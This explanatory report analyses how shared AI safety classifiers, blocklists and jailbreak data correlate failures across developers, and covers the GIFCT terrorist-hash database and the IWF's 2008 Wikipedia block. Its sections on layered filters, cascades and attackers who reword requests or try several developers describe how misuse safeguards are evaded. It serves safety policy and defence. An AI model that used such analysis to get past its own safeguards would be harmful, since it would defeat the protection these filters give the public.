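# Correlated failure when AI developers share safety classifiers and blocklists

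## What AI developers share and how correlation changes the risk

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to keep people from using them to design weapons, break into computers or make sexual images of children. They train the models to refuse such requests and add filters, including safety classifiers and blocklists. A safety classifier is a model that scores a request, an answer or an image for harm, so that the system can block it or send it to a person for review. A blocklist is a list of files, web addresses, accounts or other items that the system refuses or flags. Good filters cost money and, for some harms, need data that few organisations may lawfully hold, so AI developers have begun to use one another's filters.

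A weak developer that adopts a strong developer's filter gets better protection at once, but filters built from the same parts tend to fail on the same items. Filters that differ make different mistakes, so one may stop an attack that another misses, and a chemist whom one company turns away may get an answer from another. Failures are correlated when several filters fail on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. A monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. Correlation can help or hurt depending on who is sending the requests, and a calculation with four hypothetical developers helps show when.

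### How a request passes through the safeguards

When a user uploads a picture and asks a question about it, the system may already know something about the account. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's description of the safeguards around the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help to accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

The developer first checks the picture against a blocklist of hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A perceptual hash also matches slightly altered copies. According to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for outside developers, perceptual hashes still identify known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) after the file is resized or compressed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks uploads to its own products against databases of known CSAM (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). Lists of forbidden keywords and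 web addresses work on the same principle. These checks are fast and take little computing power, but they cannot detect anything that nobody has put on the list.

Developers use classifiers to detect new material. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes three main ways to build one. A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to judge, for example, whether a text is harmful, which is easy to set up but takes a lot of computation to run on every message. It can fine-tune a model for the task, which takes longer to develop but usually runs faster. Or it can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the protected model's activations, the numbers the model already computes while processing a message. A probe needs almost no extra computation, but because it depends on a particular model's activations,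 developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model and cannot easily share it with other companies. A fine-tuned classifier that takes only text or images as input is easier to share.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer. When the score passes a threshold, the system runs a larger, fine-tuned classifier and combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In December 2025, the system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

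The model's own trained refusals are another safeguard, between the check on the question and the check on the answer. Developers test these refusals with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were run on the model alone, with the production classifiers switched off, so an attack that succeeds in them may still fail against the product.

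The last layer reviews interactions after they happen. Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project that a user splits into innocent-looking steps or spreads over several accounts, a risk the Frontier Model Forum warns about for prompted classifiers in particular. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. Its penalties range from a warning to account closure. The company can also intervene more mildly during a conversation by adding instructions to Claude's prompt that steer the answer instead of stopping it.

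Not every developer runs every layer, and a customer's requests may pass through layers from two companies. For instance, Google's cloud platform Vertex AI puts its own CSAM classifier in front of the Anthropic models it hosts, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is in use. Other safeguards act before any request arrives. GovAI's review *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) covers filtering training data and testing models before release, as well as monitoring and access control.

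A filter can let a harmful item through (a miss, or false negative) or block a legitimate one (a false alarm, or false positive). Adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 have a "safety margin". They deliberately block some harmless requests near the line, so that a dangerous request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In biology, it began with a very broad classifier because it would otherwise have had to hold the model back until a more precise classifier was ready.

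### Five things that developers can share

Developers can exchange quite different things under the name of sharing, and most of them already change hands in some form:

- A list: companies match uploads against common CSAM hash lists, and OpenAI uses one vetted by Thorn, a child-safety organisation.
- A trained classifier: OpenAI also runs Thorn's CSAM classifier and released one of its own in November 2026, while Google and Meta publish guard models, safety classifiers that run beside a language model and check what goes in and out.
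- Training or test data: members of the Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of early 2026, and have used their agreement to develop test data on dual-use prompts.
- A written definition of harm: the Forum's members have drafted practice documents on how models should answer dual-use prompts, but a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks is still a proposal.
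- Reports of attacks: the Forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out.

Public test data also exist. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that starts from a common safety test, AILuminate, and measures how far a system's performance drops under attack.

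Written definitions are the least familiar of the things AI developers share. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers follow a definition that sorts uses into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of security professionals' daily work but look the same when a criminal does them. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to be defensive, and benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws. The proposed severity scale is another kind of definition, used to rate an attack after someone has found it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic worked on a draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws, according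 to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

These exchanges correlate filters' errors to different degrees. Two developers that run the same classifier at the same threshold make identical errors. If their thresholds differ, the laxer filter misses everything the stricter one misses. Developers that train their own models on shared data may end up with the same gaps. A shared definition involves no shared software, but if every company drew its safety margin around the same categories, a security researcher blocked by one would tend to be blocked by the others.

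There is no public evidence that the leading developers share a classifier for refusing dangerous requests about biology, chemistry or hacking. The nearest thing to a common filter is in child safety, where platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new child sexual abuse material (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*).

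### Four developers and one attacker

In a simple example, four developers each use one filter that misses a harmful request with probability 0.05, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. At one extreme, the four filters err independently. At the other, all four developers run the same filter at the same threshold, so a request that passes one passes them all.

An attacker who needs help from only one model can take the request to each of the four developers in turn. If their filters are independent and each stops the request with probability 0.95, all four stop it with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.815, and it gets through at least one with probability 1 − 0.815 = 0.185. If the developers share a filter, the other three attempts add nothing, and the probability stays at 0.05. Sharing a filter therefore reduces this attacker's chance of success by a factor of almost four. FAR.AI, a safety research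 organisation, had this kind of attacker in mind when it wrote the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which says that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

But sharing a filter raises the chance that all four systems miss the same request, from 0.05⁴ = 0.00000625 (about six in a million) with independent filters to 0.05 (fifty thousand in a million). This matters when harm grows with the number of systems that fail, as when someone wants to get the same material through every service at once. Sharing also makes it more likely that an attack goes unnoticed. If an attacker tries four independent filters, at least one will almost certainly flag the attempt, and its owner can alert the others, but a shared filter misses one attack in twenty and leaves all four developers without a warning.

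Sharing a filter also affects legitimate users. Suppose each of four companies' filters has a 0.02 probability of wrongly blocking a given harmless request. If the filters are independent, a user refused by one company can try the next, and the probability that all four refuse is 0.02⁴ = 0.00000016. If the companies share one filter, that probability is 0.02. Researchers use the term "outcome homogenisation" when the same people or items receive the same bad outcome from every decision-maker. However, sharing a filter also lowers the probability that at least one of the four refuses, from 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078 to 0.02. This helps a company whose product calls all four models and breaks when any of them declines.

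| What happens to one request | Four independent filters | One common filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, gets through at one developer or more | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| Harmful, gets through at all four | 0.00000625 | 0.05 |
| Legitimate, refused by one developer or more | 0.078 | 0.02 |
| Legitimate, refused by all four | 0.00000016 | 0.02 |

Correlation does not change the average number of errors. With or without it, a harmful request gets past 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 filters on average, and a harmless one meets 0.08 refusals. Correlation concentrates these errors in fewer, larger events. It also removes the benefit of trying another developer, both for an attacker whose request was blocked and for a scientist whose harmless request was refused.

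The assumed false-alarm rate of 2% is far too high for ordinary traffic, since Anthropic's system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic, one-fortieth as much. But it may be too low for people whose legitimate work resembles what the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic acknowledges that it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests in cybersecurity, and OpenAI warned users of Astra that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to security. An average over all users hides the group that could realistically be refused by every developer.

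The attacker in the example sends the same request four times, but a persistent attacker would reword it. OpenAI measures resistance to such attackers by giving them a budget of n attempts and counting the model as successful only if it holds every time. If every attempt had an independent chance p of success, the attacker would win with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for trying n developers with independent filters. With ten rewordings, an attacker facing the common filter gets through with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Against four independent filters he has forty attempts, and the probability is 0.87. With fifty rewordings the probabilities are 0.92 and practically 1. In relative terms, the common filter's advantage over independent filters is therefore largest against attackers who give up early. Real rewordings are not independent attempts, so the exact figures mean little,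 but the advantage shrinks in the same way whenever each new attempt adds some chance of success.

### Two layers inside one system

Developers rarely rely on a single filter. They use defence in depth, stacking several protections so that harm requires all of them to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, explains that layers let developers prevent a harmful event even if one layer fails. A second layer adds less protection the more often it fails together with the first.

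Let two layers each miss a harmful request with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each layer's result then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and the covariance is P(both miss) − p². Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0, both layers miss with probability 0.0025, so the second layer cuts the risk by a factor of twenty. With ρ = 0.6, the probability is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, so the second layer removes less than half of the risk left by the first, and with ρ = 1 it removes none. A developer that assumed independence when ρ was 0.6 would underestimate its risk by a factor of about twelve. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the mistake, because p is the same whatever the value of ρ.

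There is some evidence about which layers fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two external classifiers, both fine-tuned from language models, on about 7,000 exchanges from human jailbreak attempts. The two external classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the smaller external classifier did, although all three had been trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the smaller classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two external classifiers, and used less compute. The study measured the correlation of scores, which is not the ρ in the formula, so its values cannot simply go into the equation. Still, in this test a second filter of a different kind added more than a second filter of the same kind. An outside classifier may therefore add more or less protection to a developer's stack, depending on whether it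 differs from the existing filters or closely resembles them.

Two classifiers in a row do not always make two layers in this sense. In Anthropic's cascade, the larger classifier sees only what the probe has flagged, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage missed with probability 0.05, the cascade would miss 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 of harmful exchanges under independence and 0.069 at ρ = 0.6, so here correlation would reduce the risk. The remedy is to make the first stage flag exchanges on weak evidence. In an earlier version, the researchers set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second stage. In the production version, the probe still escalated more than a hundred exchanges for each one that the system refused.

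### When a common filter is the better one

The comparison between 0.185 and 0.05 assumed that the common filter was exactly as good as the ones it replaced. Drop that assumption, and let developer i miss with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The attacker who tries everyone fails only if every filter stops him, which happens with probability ∏(1 − pᵢ), the product of the separate chances of a catch. He succeeds with probability 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). Against a common filter with miss rate q he succeeds with probability q. The common filter is therefore better against him whenever

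q < 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

If four developers use independent filters that each fail with probability 0.05, an attacker who needs only one of them to fail succeeds with probability 0.185. A shared filter would leave this attacker worse off as long as its failure probability stayed below 0.185, more than three times that of each original filter.

The right-hand side is never smaller than the largest of the pᵢ. An attacker who tries every developer would therefore do no better if they all adopted one of the filters already in use, even the worst, because he could already have attacked the developer that uses it. If the four miss rates are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, he gets through with probability 0.355. A common filter with a miss rate of 0.10 would reduce that to 0.10, mostly by improving the fourth developer's filtering. It would also raise the best developer's miss rate tenfold, which would help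 an attacker who can reach only that developer, perhaps because only its model is capable enough for his purpose.

The condition's main weakness as a guide to policy is that it treats the four models as equally useful to the attacker, which they seldom are. If the strongest model also has the strongest filter, replacing that filter with a weaker common one can increase the most important risk, misuse of the strongest model, even when the inequality holds by a wide margin. A common minimum avoids this problem because the developer of the strongest model can keep its own filter and add the shared one.

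The assumption that filters fail independently may also be wrong. Filters that different companies built separately may already fail together to some extent, because the companies use similar methods and data. An attacker then gains less by trying every developer, so the break-even point is lower. For two developers that each have a miss rate of 0.05, it is 0.0975 if their misses are independent and 0.069 if the correlation between them is ρ = 0.6. However strongly the misses are correlated, the break-even point cannot fall below the miss rate of the weakest developer.

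The break-even point depends on the goal. If the aim is to keep all four filters from missing the same request, a common filter is better only when q < ∏pᵢ, which for four filters at 0.05 means a miss rate below 0.00000625. For a legitimate user who can go elsewhere, it is better only if its false-alarm rate is below 0.00000016. No plausible gain in quality would reach either rate, so anyone who argues for a common filter has to argue that the attacker who shops around matters more than these two cases.

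### What the example holds fixed

Sharing changes the miss rate itself, sometimes drastically. If the four developers pool their independent filters and each blocks whatever any of the four flags, every developer misses a harmful request only when all four filters do, with probability 0.00000625. The developers' errors are now perfectly correlated, but the chance that an attacker who tries all four gets through has fallen from 0.185 to 0.00000625. High correlation therefore doesn't prove that sharing is harmful. The drawback of pooling is that all four developers now refuse a legitimate user with probability 0.078. Sharing can also raise the miss rate if developers replace a filter that fitted their own product with a general one that is cheaper to run.

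Sharing a filter can also raise the reward for finding a flaw. Suppose a working attack on one developer is worth V to the attacker and costs c in time and money to find. If each developer has its own filter, the search is worthwhile when V is greater than c. If four developers share a filter, the same attack may work against all of them, and the search is worthwhile when 4V is greater than c, so attackers have reason to look for flaws that were previously too expensive to find. The factor of four is an upper limit, because someone who needs one answer gains little from getting it four times. Finding a flaw still takes effort. Red-teamers recruited by Anthropic to attack its production system spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous target questions,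 and it took 30 hours to find. Defenders can also pool their testing, so four companies that would each pay for 434 hours could put all 1,736 into one filter.

Third, the example leaves out repair time. An attack that works on several separate filters stays useful until the slowest developer has fixed its filter. Gleave explains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers currently report jailbreaks to each company separately, and that developers set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee that they will act. If four developers needed 2, 5, 10 and 30 days, the attacker would have 30 days. If they shared one filter and its maintainer needed 5 days, the attacker would have only 5, but the developer that could have finished in 2 would have to wait. The gain also depends on how the fix is delivered. A classifier that its maker runs as an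 online service improves for every customer at once, but a company that has downloaded a guard model keeps the flaw until it installs the new version.

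## The GIFCT hash database and the "content cartel" critique

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared blocklist for internet companies, a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. When one member company judges an item to be terrorist material, the others can find copies of it on their own services, so a website run by one person can use decisions that Google or Meta paid for. Sharing can also spread one company's mistake to many others. Nobody outside the membership can look up what the database contains. The database has existed long enough for critics to make detailed criticisms and for GIFCT to answer some of them with reforms.

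### How rivals came to share a list

Facebook had matched uploads against lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) since 2010, using PhotoDNA, a hashing technology that Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed in 2009. In 2016 the large platforms were wary of doing the same for terrorist content. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that executives worried that legitimate speech would end up in the database, because people disagree far more about what counts as terrorist speech than about what counts as CSAM. One technology officer predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of the database.

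By the end of 2016 the companies had changed their minds. After the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European Union legislators had threatened to pass laws unless the industry took "voluntary" steps. In December, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft announced a joint initiative, which led to the founding of GIFCT in June 2017 (Heller, 2019, *Combating Terrorist-Related Content Through AI and Information Sharing*).

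In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Over the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed about 300,000 more, roughly one in five of the total, that had got past its upload checks. Heller cites the episode to show the technical limits of hash sharing. Governments and the public mostly demanded that the companies do more, and the companies promised to expand GIFCT, which has since become an independent nonprofit.

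Thirteen companies shared hashes in 2018. GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024 and 44 when GIFCT (2026) reported on its annual forum in November 2026. Companies that joined in 2025 included TikTok, Roblox, GitHub and one leading AI developer, Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Members get access to the database, but not all of them connect to it, so Anthropic's membership doesn't establish that it checks uploads to Claude against the terrorist hashes. At the end of 2024, GIFCT named 24 services that had connected or were connecting.

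### From one company's judgement to everyone's filter

To add an entry, a member first finds an item on its own service and judges that it fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the published rules for what belongs in the database. The member computes a hash from the raw file, so the hash doesn't identify the platform or the user. It then enters the hash with a label giving the reason. The label may refer to an organisation on a United Nations sanctions list, a particular attack, or a kind of behaviour, such as recruitment. GIFCT stores only hashes and labels and never receives the file.

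Other members compare the hashes with content on their own services. When a company finds a match, GIFCT's rules let it remove the item, send it to a moderator or leave it up, depending on its own terms of service. In its report on 2024, GIFCT (2025) stresses that adding a hash triggers no automatic action on anyone else's platform.

The database also has a procedure for corrections. Any participating member can record whether it agrees with an entry, and the others can see this feedback. The company that submitted the hash may then delete it. It may also delete a hash after reviewing its own submissions, when people's use of the content has changed, or when it no longer keeps the original file. GIFCT describes all of these steps as optional.

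### What the database contains

At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes, up from a little over 100,000 in 2018. These hashes represented about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and about 200 texts from PDF files.

About 91% of the hashes carried a behavioural label. Of these, 75.94% were labelled as glorification of terrorist acts, 16.65% as graphic violence, 5.27% as recruitment and instruction, and 2.14% as imminent credible threats. Glorification therefore made up about 69% of all hashes (0.7594 × 0.91), close to its 72% share in an early count of the database.

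Glorification is also the category people are most likely to disagree about. A clip of armed men parading through a captured town may be propaganda on one account, news on another and evidence on a third. The hash is the same in all three cases because it describes only the file, not who posted it or why. Brian Fishman, then Facebook's head of counterterrorism, acknowledged that academics, journalists and activists opposed to extremism share terrorist material for legitimate reasons. GIFCT describes its taxonomy as an attempt to capture "areas of strong consensus" among members, but GIFCT's *The Definitions and Legislation Project* also notes that there is no globally agreed definition of terrorism.

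At the end of 2024, only about 2% of hashes had any feedback from other members, and nearly all of it was agreement. The database has no record of a second company checking the original judgement on the other 98%, although some companies may have done so without recording it.

### Why Douek called such arrangements cartels

Douek, a legal scholar, uses "content cartel" for an arrangement in which platforms jointly remove content or users "without adequate oversight". Her complaint is about oversight of speech rather than competition law, and she spends much of the essay explaining why platforms have good reasons to cooperate.

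Terrorist groups move when a platform expels them. After Telegram purged accounts linked to the Islamic State, they went to the app Riot, and when Riot cracked down they went to TamTam, which was smaller and less able to respond. More competition between platforms would not solve this and might give such groups more places to go. Small companies also cannot build every tool themselves. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its system for finding copyright violations, and if regulators demanded comparable technology from everyone, only the largest companies could comply.

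Cooperation can even protect speech. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with people spreading Islamic State propaganda. Much of it was in Arabic, which he struggled to moderate. One option was to remove all Arabic content, but joining GIFCT gave him a narrower way to remove the propaganda. In this case, adopting other companies' judgements probably reduced false alarms, because removing all Arabic content would also have removed legitimate posts.

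Platforms also cooperate to spread the blame for unpopular decisions. When Apple removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones from iTunes, other large platforms soon followed. Douek doubts that they had all weighed the case separately and happened to finish at the same time. The decisions were strongly correlated, even though no database or classifier linked them, because each company preferred not to act alone.

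The essay then describes four problems. A user whose video several platforms have removed may be unable to find out which company made the original decision, and each platform can blame the others. Joint action also gives decisions more authority than they may deserve. After Christchurch, GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes, but no outsider could check whether these included news reports with a few seconds of footage, or what share of the circulating versions they covered. Large companies also gain influence over small ones, which then apply the large companies' idea of glorification. Finally, uniform results suggest a consensus that may not exist. If twenty platforms remove an item, an observer may assume that twenty companies examined it when only one did.

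Douek argues that such arrangements also tend to spread. Critics object that central censorship is dangerous, the companies and governments involved reply that the threat is grave and the scope narrow, and the resulting system becomes the model for the next one. Platforms began by cooperating on CSAM, which is illegal and comparatively easy to define. Errors still occurred, including one in 2008 that kept most British users from editing Wikipedia. Platforms then extended their cooperation to terrorism and later to covert influence campaigns. In 2019, Facebook, Twitter and Google removed accounts they linked to a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong protests. Facebook had acted on a tip from Twitter, and Google described its removals as consistent with those of the other two. Researchers soon found that Twitter had also removed innocent accounts. By 2020, politicians and researchers were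 proposing similar cooperation on deepfakes and hate speech.

Douek's critique also covers shared classifiers. Jigsaw, a technology incubator that Google created, offered other sites Perspective, a model that scores comments for toxicity, and the Latin American network Taringa! used it. Researchers worried that the model treated marginalised groups worse than others. Douek was concerned that sharing such a model would carry biases in one company's data into another company's moderation.

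Douek would allow platforms to cooperate readily where content is illegal and fairly easy to define, and where small companies cannot build the detection tools they need. CSAM meets these conditions, and footage of extreme violence such as the Christchurch video might. If content is legal, and people reasonably disagree about it, and there is no technical tool to share, each platform should decide alone and defend its decision in public. Douek gives "glorification of terrorism" as an example, yet glorification is the largest category in the GIFCT database. In the cases between, the decision whether to cooperate should depend on evidence about how common the content is, how accurate the tools are, how much harm is at stake and how contested the definition is.

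The essay also lists conditions for any cooperation that goes ahead:

- Independent experts and civil society groups need access to the information that would let them check decisions, and the power to demand it.
- Governments that push companies to cooperate should require independent human rights audits.
- Published figures should allow outsiders to audit the system, and should reward accuracy as well as the number of hashes added.
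- A successful appeal on one platform should feed back into the common database.
- Smaller companies should have a say in the standards and be able to adjust the tools, as customers of the internet company Cloudflare can with its CSAM scanner.
- Outsiders should test the technology for bias.

### The charges against the database

Heller and Emma Llansó, a free-expression advocate whose work Douek cites, objected early on that outsiders could not inspect the database. In 2019 Heller found that one of the four main member companies maintained it and that nobody outside audited it. GIFCT has since let outsiders examine how the system works. In 2024, researchers from the terrorism research consortium START led a review of the inclusion criteria and of how members use the database, with experts from six government and civil society organisations. Checking whether individual entries are correct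 would be harder, because GIFCT does not hold the original files and a hash is extremely difficult to turn back into a picture. An auditor would have to ask the submitting companies for the files, which some may have deleted under their own retention rules.

Such an audit could be small. If members still held the files, independent reviewers could draw a random sample of 1,000 from the 408,000 items and compare each with the taxonomy. If about 1% of the items were wrongly listed, the sample would measure that rate to within roughly 0.6 percentage points. GIFCT's published account of the database for 2024 gives no such error rate, nor does it report how many matches members found or how many of those they removed. If one entry in 200 were wrong, about 2,040 items would be wrongly listed, and no one could tell from the published figures whether the true number is higher or lower.

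GIFCT requires its members to be able to handle appeals, so a user can generally contest a removal on the platform where it happened. But a successful appeal changes nothing on other platforms unless the first platform records its disagreement in the database and then either the submitting company deletes the hash or other members notice the disagreement and act on it. The first platform doesn't have to record its disagreement, nor does the submitting company have to delete the hash. Heller also pointed out that a platform may block matching content before it appears, so people may not know an error has occurred. Douek's demand for an appeal that reaches every member remains unmet, as far as GIFCT's published procedures show.

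The most serious harm in the critics' case is the loss of war-crimes evidence. The Syrian Archive, a nonprofit that preserves footage of the Syrian war, had backed up 1,177,394 videos between 2012 and 2018. Google had taken down 123,229 of them, a little over a tenth. The group's founder, Hadi Al-Khatib, blamed YouTube's use of machine learning from 2017. However, these removals were by one company, and neither Heller nor Douek traces any of them to GIFCT's database. They show that a large platform can misjudge many such videos. A company that misjudges a video may also submit its hash to the database, but how often that has happened is unknown.

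The complaint about Arabic-language speech has a similar gap. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has documented many wrongful removals by social media platforms, but Douek cites them as evidence about moderation in general. GIFCT's early rules do give a reason to expect uneven errors. They covered only groups on the United Nations list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State, and in 2019 Heller found that the content came mostly from the Islamic State, with less from white supremacists. A list built this way exposes people who post about wars in Syria or Iraq to more false alarms, and every member that relies on it misses the same far-right material. Still, an Arabic speaker could have been worse off without the database, at least on JustPaste.it.

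Cindy Cohn, the EFF's executive director, feared government pressure. "I wouldn't want a central location where censorship decisions get made," she said. Governments helped bring the database about by threatening the companies with legislation. Officials also make bad requests. In April 2019 a French police unit told the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a page of Project Gutenberg's public-domain books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. That notice went to a single website. Heller found that GIFCT's database is designed to give authorities no direct access, so they must approach companies one by one. But a company that gave in to such a request could submit the hash itself, and the public would not know because it cannot see who submitted what. There is no documented case of a government getting an item into the database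 this way.

The prediction that the database would widen has held up best. GIFCT added attackers' footage of their own violence in 2019, and manifestos and branded propaganda after 2021. Its incident labels now cover a bank shooting in Louisville and a high school shooting in Iowa, under a procedure for terrorist and mass violence events. Companies have also begun to share more kinds of data. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) describes a wider industry shift from hashes to "signals" such as usernames and web addresses, which the child-safety programme Lantern also carries. Someone whose username is wrongly listed could lose accounts on several services, rather than the single file they would lose to a wrongly listed hash. GIFCT's own taxonomy still does not cover influence campaigns or ordinary hate speech.

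The benefits are almost as hard to measure as the errors. YouTube removed 150,000 videos for violent extremism in the second half of 2017, and Twitter suspended over 1.2 million terrorist accounts between 2015 and 2017, but neither figure measures what the companies gained from one another's hashes. After a gunman livestreamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, GIFCT received credit for keeping the video from going viral. Douek notes that outsiders could verify neither this success nor the 800 hashes from Christchurch.

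### What GIFCT changed and what its defenders say

GIFCT's main defence is that members decide for themselves what to do with a match. If they all decided carefully, they would treat matches only as items to look at, and other companies would rarely repeat one company's mistake. But careful review takes staff. Douek doubted that most small companies had the time to check each match, and a case study of JustPaste.it found that joining took a lot of work even when the site relied on the labels already in the database. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion in October 2025 made the same point about small platforms. Small companies, which gain the most from the database, are therefore also the most likely to copy its mistakes.

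GIFCT also commissioned a human rights impact assessment from the consultancy BSR, published in 2021. One of its main recommendations was to open the board to companies other than the four founders. GIFCT's *2025* (2025) records that members elected Discord and Twitch to the board in late 2025, and in 2026 GIFCT opened another elected seat. These changes partly meet Douek's demand that smaller companies share in decisions. They do little for people outside the industry, because the civil society and government representatives on GIFCT's advisory committee can only advise. GIFCT is now replacing that committee with an advisory council.

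Transparency has improved more clearly. GIFCT's first transparency report, in 2019, was about 1,500 words long and contained little new information. The report for 2024 breaks down the database by label and incident, gives the rate of feedback and explains why members delete hashes. GIFCT also presents a small fall in the total number of hashes as progress, because members removed entries they no longer considered necessary. That partly answers Douek's worry that the figures gave companies an incentive to add hashes regardless of quality.

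GIFCT supplemented the United Nations list with categories of behaviour, which allowed it to include far-right attackers whom the old rules left out. Christchurch now accounts for 30.68% of the hashes with incident labels, and the racist attack in Buffalo, New York, for 15.63%. The change reduced a shared blind spot, but companies now have to decide what counts as glorification, which is less clear-cut than whether a group appears on a list.

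One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion argued that not using shared hashes at all probably carries larger human rights risks than using them, especially for children and potential victims of violence. The argument is strong for CSAM, since copies of the same images circulate for years and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to post them. It is weaker for glorification. The participant did not estimate either risk. Participants also suggested measures such as human review of high-risk matches, limits on bulk downloads and a way for people to contest an entry. These would reduce errors without closing the database, though small members often can't afford human review.

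### What carries over to AI filters

An AI developer that checks uploads against a shared hash list takes on the same weaknesses. Like a small platform, a small AI developer that adopts a guard model because it cannot afford its own safety team probably has no one who can review what the model blocks. It can adjust the model's threshold, but this changes the results for a whole class of requests, so it cannot correct a single mistake.

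Anyone can download an open guard model, run it on thousands of test prompts and publish what it wrongly blocks. Outsiders cannot test GIFCT's database this way, because only members can search it. A jailbreak collection that companies exchange privately is more like GIFCT's database, since outsiders cannot see which prompts it contains or who labelled them harmful.

Errors in a shared classifier are harder to correct than errors in the hash database. If GIFCT's members agree that a hash is wrong, the company that submitted it can delete that entry without affecting the others. A classifier's maker has to retrain it or add an exception, and either change can alter the results for other requests. For an appeal to apply at every company, it would therefore have to go to the classifier's maker, and users would need to know which classifier had blocked their requests.

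The harm to the user also differs. The public may lose the only copy of a video from Syria when a platform removes it, whereas a user whose AI model refuses to analyse the video still has the file and may be able to try another model. Shared reports about accounts would be more serious, since a person whom one developer wrongly flagged might lose access to several services at once.

Shared AI classifiers raise nearly the same disputes over definitions. Security researchers and AI developers can disagree about whether exploit code is legitimate research, much as journalists and platforms disagree about what counts as glorification. If developers all adopted one company's categories, a researcher who was refused by each of them might mistake the refusals for the industry's considered view.

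## Errors that spread through shared lists and updates

Outsiders cannot trace a mistaken hash from the GIFCT member that submitted it to the members that acted on it. In three other cases, how the error spread is public. British internet providers applied a blocklist entry without judging it themselves. Antivirus companies copied a rival's verdict, and their agreement looked like independent confirmation. Millions of computers crashed on the same morning because they had all received the same faulty update.

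### How one blocklist entry stopped people editing Wikipedia

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British body, funded by the internet industry, that takes reports of CSAM from the public. It keeps a list of web addresses where such material is hosted abroad, and internet providers block those addresses. In December 2008 someone reported a Wikipedia page that showed a nude photograph of a child, the cover of a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions. The IWF judged the picture "potentially illegal" and listed two addresses, the article about the album and a page describing the image file.

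The IWF sent its list to most British providers twice a day, according to *Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia* (2008), a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The new entries went out around midday on Friday 5 December. The IWF said that 95% of residential providers used the list, according to Walsh's *Censorship in the United Kingdom disenfranchises tens of thousands of Wikipedia editors* (2008), written for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *The IWF Blocking List* (2009), the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton noted that the counting method behind such coverage figures was unclear and that some providers did not filter all their customers.

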